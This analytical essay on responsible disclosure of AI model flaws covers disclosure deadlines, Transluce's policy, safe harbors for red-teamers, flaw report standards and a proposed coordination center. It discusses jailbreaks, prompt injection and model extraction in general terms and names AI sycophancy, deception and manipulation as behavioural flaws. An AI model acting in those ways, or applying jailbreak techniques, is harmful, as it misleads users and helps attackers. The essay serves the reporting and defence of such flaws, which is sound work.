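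Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of flaws in a model's outputs include how often the bad outputs appear for relevant prompts. That rate gives both sides a baseline. CERT/CC stated that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the two jailbreaks, but it gave no success rates from before or after the changes. McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures against the traffic flaw and found that each weakened the attack but none stopped it completely, so a provider that had deployed one of them had only partly fixed the flaw.

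If the publication date depended on a fix, the finder and the developer could argue about these rates for months. Project Zero's new rule would suit AI models well because it sets the date whether or not the flaw is fixed. The developer has until the deadline to make the attack succeed as rarely as possible, and the finder then publishes the success rate along with the flaw.

A period of secrecy after a fix, like the 30 days in Anthropic's rule for software, is also less necessary. When a developer changes a model on its own servers, most users get the change immediately, and attackers have no patch to analyze. But customers who use an older version, or a copy on another company's servers, may remain exposed, as apparently happened in the ChatGPT case.

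### When the details are the danger

Publishing a software flaw becomes safer as more users install the patch. Publishing a jailbreak does not become safer in this way if the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are free to download, because the developer cannot recall old copies. Nasr and colleagues shared their findings with the makers of the open models they studied, but those makers could not remove memorized text from copies already downloaded. A deadline might still get a developer to improve its next release.

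Some details remain dangerous even if the developer fixes the model. For example, a transcript in which a chatbot gives workable instructions for a nerve agent is still hazardous after the chatbot is repaired. According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart favors disclosing the purpose and methods of a test but withholding hazardous datasets and insights about jailbreaks. Besides preventing misuse, withholding test material keeps it out of later models' training data. Those models could otherwise do well on the test without being any safer.

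Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, calls for prompt disclosure because it does harm in ordinary use, without an attacker. Keeping it secret for 90 days mainly protects the developer's reputation, while users who knew about it could discount the model's praise or switch to another product.

### Transluce's sixty-day limit

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has written a policy to account for these differences. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

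Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if Transluce can reproduce it, people widely agree that it is undesirable, it could soon give malicious actors real help in causing concrete harm, and it has a specific, feasible technical fix. Most traditional security bugs qualify, as do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of forbidden requests.

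Transluce generally reports these vulnerabilities to the developer first. If the system is already public, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of the report, unless the two sides agree on a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also publish sooner. Still, an AI company with a severe flaw in its model could get twice as long as the 30 days that Anthropic will give a volunteer maintainer with a severe bug. The extra time may be justified because a model's behavior is hard to change without damaging its other abilities.

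The requirement that a flaw be fixable causes some trouble, because someone has to decide at the outset whether the developer can fix it. Transluce makes that judgment itself, so a developer cannot stop the countdown by disagreeing, but the developer usually knows more about what is feasible. Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, yet one without a feasible fix doesn't meet the definition, so some of the most dangerous flaws may have no deadline.

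Transluce mostly studies behavioral flaws, including sycophancy, deception, manipulation and poor responses to mental health problems. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to act within a reasonable notice period, and whether keeping the flaw secret would make the public safer.

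For transferable vulnerabilities, Transluce may also inform other developers and the platforms that host the affected systems. The policy does not specify whether a developer informed on day 40 has a full 60 days from that date or only the 20 days left of the original 60.

### The exceptions

Transluce may permanently withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a chemical weapon. It considers this especially important for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. The developer may receive more detail than the public.

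Transluce may also withhold some of its attack prompts from everyone, including the developer, so that later tests stay valid. For example, if it shares 80 of 100 prompts, the developer might train the model to refuse exactly those 80. Transluce can then try the other 20. If none of the shared prompts still work but 30% of the withheld ones do, the developer has mostly patched the examples rather than the underlying flaw.

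Transluce may give a developer no advance notice if the developer has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. This makes sense for the researcher, since a warning gives a hostile company time to threaten a lawsuit. It also gives companies a reason to offer a safe harbor. But if Transluce publishes before a fix, the company's users are exposed, even though they had no say in its legal policy.

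The exception for binding agreements is the most worrying. Transluce sometimes gets privileged access to a system by signing a nondisclosure agreement, which may prevent it from following its own policy. It promises to keep to the spirit of the policy within those limits. Since privileged access is likely to turn up flaws that outsiders would miss, a developer could use the contract to keep some of the most important findings private indefinitely. (Transluce may also redact sensitive personal information, which is hard to object to.)

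### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

Transluce designed its policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. Transluce says the requirement is for evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during their evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, released the standard on December 4, 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page.

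Organizations that test AI systems differ in how much weight they put on publication. HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, says in its *Responsible disclosure policy* that its primary concern is helping vendors fix vulnerabilities and advising those affected. Transluce also wants to keep developers accountable and protect its freedom to publish.

A policy that relies on judgment depends on the independence of the people who judge. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has many loopholes on independence. Its checklist covers staff who work on an evaluation while also working for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who recently left the company or are discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage. An evaluator that hopes to be invited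 back has a reason to grant another extension, or to decide that a flaw is better kept private.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* called for stronger conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, evaluators would have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and be transparent about their methods, findings and access. If companies accept those terms, they will be less able to use nondisclosure agreements to hide flaws.

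### Deadline or discretion

The best argument for a fixed date is that a developer can almost always ask for more time. Asking is even easier with AI than with ordinary software, because the developer can always try to reduce an attack's success rate a little further. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* came out only after every affected product had a mitigation, which worked because the companies cooperated. If McDonald and Bar Or had followed the same rule, the providers that declined to act or never replied could have blocked publication forever, leaving users unaware that their conversations were less private than they seemed.

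A deadline is appropriate for security flaws that a developer can remove or greatly reduce, including many jailbreaks of models it hosts. These flaws are close enough to software vulnerabilities for the same incentives to work. All affected developers should have the same deadline and, if possible, hear about the flaw at the same time.

Deciding case by case when to publish is better than a fixed deadline if no fix exists and the details would mainly help attackers, as with a jailbreak that gets weapons instructions out of a downloadable model. A deadline cannot push a developer to make a repair that nobody knows how to make, so publishing the jailbreak would do harm without speeding up a fix. Case-by-case timing is also better for behavioral flaws such as sycophancy, because any waiting period may be too long. Even then, a limit of about 60 days would be useful in case the evaluator keeps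 agreeing to wait.

The hardest case is a dangerous jailbreak of a popular hosted model that the developer has tried and failed to fix. Publishing the prompt would let attackers use it, but saying nothing would let the developer keep selling the model to customers who don't know about the problem. One compromise is to disclose on a fixed date that the jailbreak exists, how often it works and what the developer has done about it, but withhold the prompt. Transluce's exception for hazardous information would allow this but does not require it. Outsiders could not fully check the finding, and the announcement might give attackers a useful clue, as the PHP case suggests.

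## Safe harbors, flaw reports and a coordination center

A disclosure deadline is only useful if the finder is free to test the product and publish the results, and if the vendor accepts the report. Researchers can install most software on their own machines and look for bugs there, but to test ChatGPT or Claude they need an account, which means accepting terms that forbid much of what a tester does. The company can close the account at any time, and it can also decide that the finding isn't a vulnerability and ignore it.

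*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) lists what people tend to do when they find a flaw in an AI model: keep quiet because they don't know whom to tell, email one company, or post the flaw on social media before someone else gets the credit. Many flaws therefore never get a disclosure deadline. Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, has led several proposals to change this.

### Protection from lawsuits and suspensions

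Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to offer two safe harbors, only for researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The legal safe harbor would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and under the technical one, the company would promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts. Both would cover research into any kind of flaw, including getting a model to produce things that the company's usage policy prohibits. Most protections at the time covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account.

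The legal promise mainly concerns two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. A company could argue that a jailbreak does this, though the legal analysis is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets companies sue people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The nearest AI case that Longpre and colleagues cite is a New York Times copyright suit, which OpenAI tried to get dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT in its research.

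A promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers gives them little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so either could have withdrawn its protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies give up this discretion. Longpre and Appel later proposed that a company should not sue unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules.

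The promise would not cover crimes, because only governments can protect researchers from prosecution. Producing certain images is illegal in some places whatever the purpose, and some violations of both laws are criminal offenses.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had already lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, but they describe an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney suspended the artist repeatedly, without warning or explanation, and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees. These reports show that suspensions occur, but not how often, because they come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues.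 They also don't cover people who were too worried to start such research.

Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors thought it was still unclear which activities this protected.

The paper suggests two ways to provide the technical safe harbor. Independent bodies such as universities could decide which researchers get access, and would be responsible for any misuse by the people they approved. Or companies could keep suspending accounts but let researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. An appendix combines the two. Researchers register a project in advance, listing their affiliation, the forbidden topics they plan to test and a timeline. If the company's systems flag the account, staff check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized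 institution, whether the violations match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If the company still suspends the account, the researcher can appeal and might get an answer within 30 days.

### Would bad actors claim the protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterward, so claiming to be a researcher would not be enough to protect someone caught misusing a model. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would have no protection, and the company could sue them as before.

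This is a good answer for lawsuits, which concern past conduct, but a weaker one for suspensions, because a company suspends an account to stop harm that may be happening now. By the time a reviewer finds out that a supposed researcher wanted to make a nerve agent, that person may already have the instructions. The authors accept that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty, and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

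Registration helps with this but excludes some of the people the proposal is meant to protect. The artist whom Midjourney suspended might well have failed the check for affiliation with a recognized institution. Someone who finds a flaw during ordinary use won't have registered a plan to look for it.

A safe harbor can also undermine a deadline. If researchers are protected only while they follow the company's disclosure rules, and those rules forbid publication before a fix, then anyone who publishes on day 90 can be sued. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy was that researchers should not disclose a vulnerability to the public or a third party without notice from the company. Anthropic also said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. But read literally, the rule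 would stop a researcher from warning other developers whose models have the same flaw. A safe harbor should therefore state the longest a researcher can be made to wait before publishing, and let the researcher tell other affected developers at once.

### One report for many companies

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors from AI companies, universities, security firms and nonprofits turned to what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form, the AI Flaw Report, with fields for:

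- the system affected and the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is

The dates matter more than for ordinary software, because a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone, and the flaw may be gone by the time somebody checks.

The group also wants companies to offer flaw bounties, which would reward people for finding safety and trustworthiness problems, as many companies already do for security bugs. Longpre says that Google alone paid researchers $12 million in one year for finding problems in its software, while most kinds of AI flaw earned nothing. Broad bounties would be harder to run because almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something false. A company would need to set a threshold for how serious or frequent the behavior has to be before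 it pays.

The most ambitious part is the group's Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass on reports. It might send a single report to the suppliers of training data, the model's developer, the sites that host the model, the makers of apps built on it and government agencies. For example, a report of a jailbreak that works on many models would go to all of their developers, while a report of poisoned training data would also go to the data's suppliers. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay.

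Unlike Project Zero, Longpre and Appel don't propose the same number of days for everyone. For sensitive flaws, the center would set an appropriate period and help handle requests for extensions. It could start the disclosure period for all developers at the same time, which CERT/CC did not manage for the two jailbreaks it handled in 2025. But it would also be under pressure to grant more time. If it started from a published default and announced each extension, outsiders could at least see how often it departed from the default.

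### Who decides that it is a flaw

A system for routing flaw reports is of little use if the recipient denies that there is a flaw. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) designed a process for such disputes. The vendor would first publish a detailed model card stating what the system is for and which known problems the vendor does not expect to solve soon. Behavior that contradicts the card would count as a flaw.

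Suppose a vendor promises in the card for its image generator that the model's pictures of doctors and other professionals match the demographics of the United States. A finder disagrees and submits a set of prompts and the resulting images. The vendor might reject the report, arguing that the finder picked unrepresentative examples. The finder could then appeal to an independent panel, which could ask for the vendor's own data and review it in confidence. If the panel sided with the finder, the vendor would have to start work on the problem. The system would keep the examples and rerun the prompts on later versions of the model. That would help with flaws that a developer can reduce but not remove, and with flaws that return after an update.

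The weak point is that the vendor writes the card and could promise so little that few problems would count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the vendor never listed it. A vendor could also dispute a report just to delay publication, so the disclosure deadline should keep running during the appeal.

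The two proposals fit together fairly well, since the center would decide who hears about a flaw and when, and the panel would decide whether a reported problem is a flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that hundreds of testers have tried ideas from this line of work at DEF CON, a hacker conference; getting a company to accept a ruling it dislikes is harder.

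### What vendors accept

Current practice is far from either proposal. Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found no disclosure channel at 36% of them. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies, and even those policies often excluded flaws specific to AI models.

| Type of flaw | Policies that named it | Policies that accepted it |
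|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text a model reads) | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 7 | 1 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs or threaten their own intellectual property. The numbers are small, and a company that doesn't mention jailbreaks may still accept a report of one. Still, only 5% of vendors accepted reports of discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, which made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that the researchers examined.

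To explain their exclusions, eight of the vendors said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Others said the behavior was hard to reproduce or posed little risk. Google said a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behavior "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly."

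Some of this is reasonable, since a bounty program that pays for each bug and then closes the case doesn't suit a problem that needs months of research. That is a reason to handle the report differently, but it doesn't justify refusing it. The point about the user's own session also leaves out the main danger of a jailbreak, which is that the user may get help to hurt somebody else.

Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. The policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in most other respects, so the gap probably reflects how developed a company's policy is overall. The percentages imply that about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, had such a clause. Fewer would protect someone studying jailbreaks, because a safe harbor may cover only research that the policy allows.

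### Company terms and the law

In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic went furthest. OpenAI had expanded its safe harbor, Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers disclosed the results properly, and Anthropic had begun paying for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Such a bounty does little for someone studying bias or bad medical advice.

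In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for others, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if somebody else does. Johnson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still kept tighter control over their research programs, with OpenAI choosing the members of its testing network. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page, adopting the safe harbor does not change what a company's program covers, so a company can display the safe harbor badge and still exclude jailbreaks.

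American law has changed less. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson this does not necessarily cover all AI research. A 2023 petition asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA for research on bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which thought researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over access, not section 1201. If that is right, protection from account suspension would help researchers more than another exemption.

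*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten state bills on advanced AI, four of which are now law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers and create no new offenses for researchers, but none has a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an AI model. Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks will block more requests that merely look like hacking. Its concern is for people who use a model to test other systems, but the same filters could easily block requests from people testing the model itself.

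Connecticut's law comes closest to helping. It defines a cyberattack as access that does damage and is either unauthorized or exceeds authorization, so an authorized test isn't a cyberattack. But a company's terms may determine what counts as authorized, and those terms often forbid testing.

Europe has concentrated on making companies accept reports. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, published in late 2025, which requires organizations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and to have a plan for flaws in models they cannot easily update. The standard is not binding by itself, though regulators and large customers may come to expect compliance. (Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programs.) The standard could reduce the 36% share of vendors that have no reporting channel, but it will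 probably do less for flaws such as sycophancy because it is a cybersecurity standard.

Klyman and colleagues think lawmakers should require safe harbors if companies don't offer them, as the European Union already requires some protection for research on social media. Meanwhile, evaluators can also apply a little pressure, as Transluce does by linking advance notice to a safe harbor.

### Is there a center yet?

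Parts of a coordination center exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to. The other ten had no dedicated place for a finder to state a disclosure deadline.

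The group then built its own system, also called FLARE-AI. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The system directs people with such images to the proper authorities, because even submitting them as evidence can be illegal. Other reports require six answers and allow up to 30. The finder then gets a report in a standard format that computers can read, and chooses who should receive it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could otherwise take a day or more. When they released FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was a working demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

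FLARE-AI passes on reports, but someone still has to check them, find other affected vendors and set the publication date. CERT/CC can do that work. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC's existing platform for software vulnerabilities, and Carnegie Mellon University says that CERT/CC's experts will review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline would presumably apply. CERT/CC is the closest existing match to the proposed center and has decades of practice. But its form is for vulnerabilities, so a finder with evidence that several chatbots give dangerous advice to depressed users may still have no coordinator.

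*White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes a newer US government program with a similar-sounding job. It shares information about software flaws discovered by AI and helps patch them, but it was not set up for flaws in the AI models themselves. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, although the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

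Longpre and Appel don't say in their summary who would pay for a center. AI developers can afford it, and they would benefit from hearing about flaws that finders now report only to their competitors. But a center that depended on their money would find it hard to refuse them extensions. Government money has supported CERT/CC, but a Chinese or French developer may not trust an American agency with its unfixed flaws, and some finders would suspect that intelligence services might keep useful jailbreaks for themselves. A mix of funding from governments, foundations and developers seems safest, provided no single funder could close the center by withdrawing, though it would be slow to arrange.

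Trust in the center also depends on what it stores. A collection of working attacks on every major model would attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally, but a center that manages deadlines has to record who knows about each flaw and since when. It could keep the dates and a short description on one system and leave the attack prompts with the finder and the affected developers. This would slow coordination, but a break-in would expose much less.
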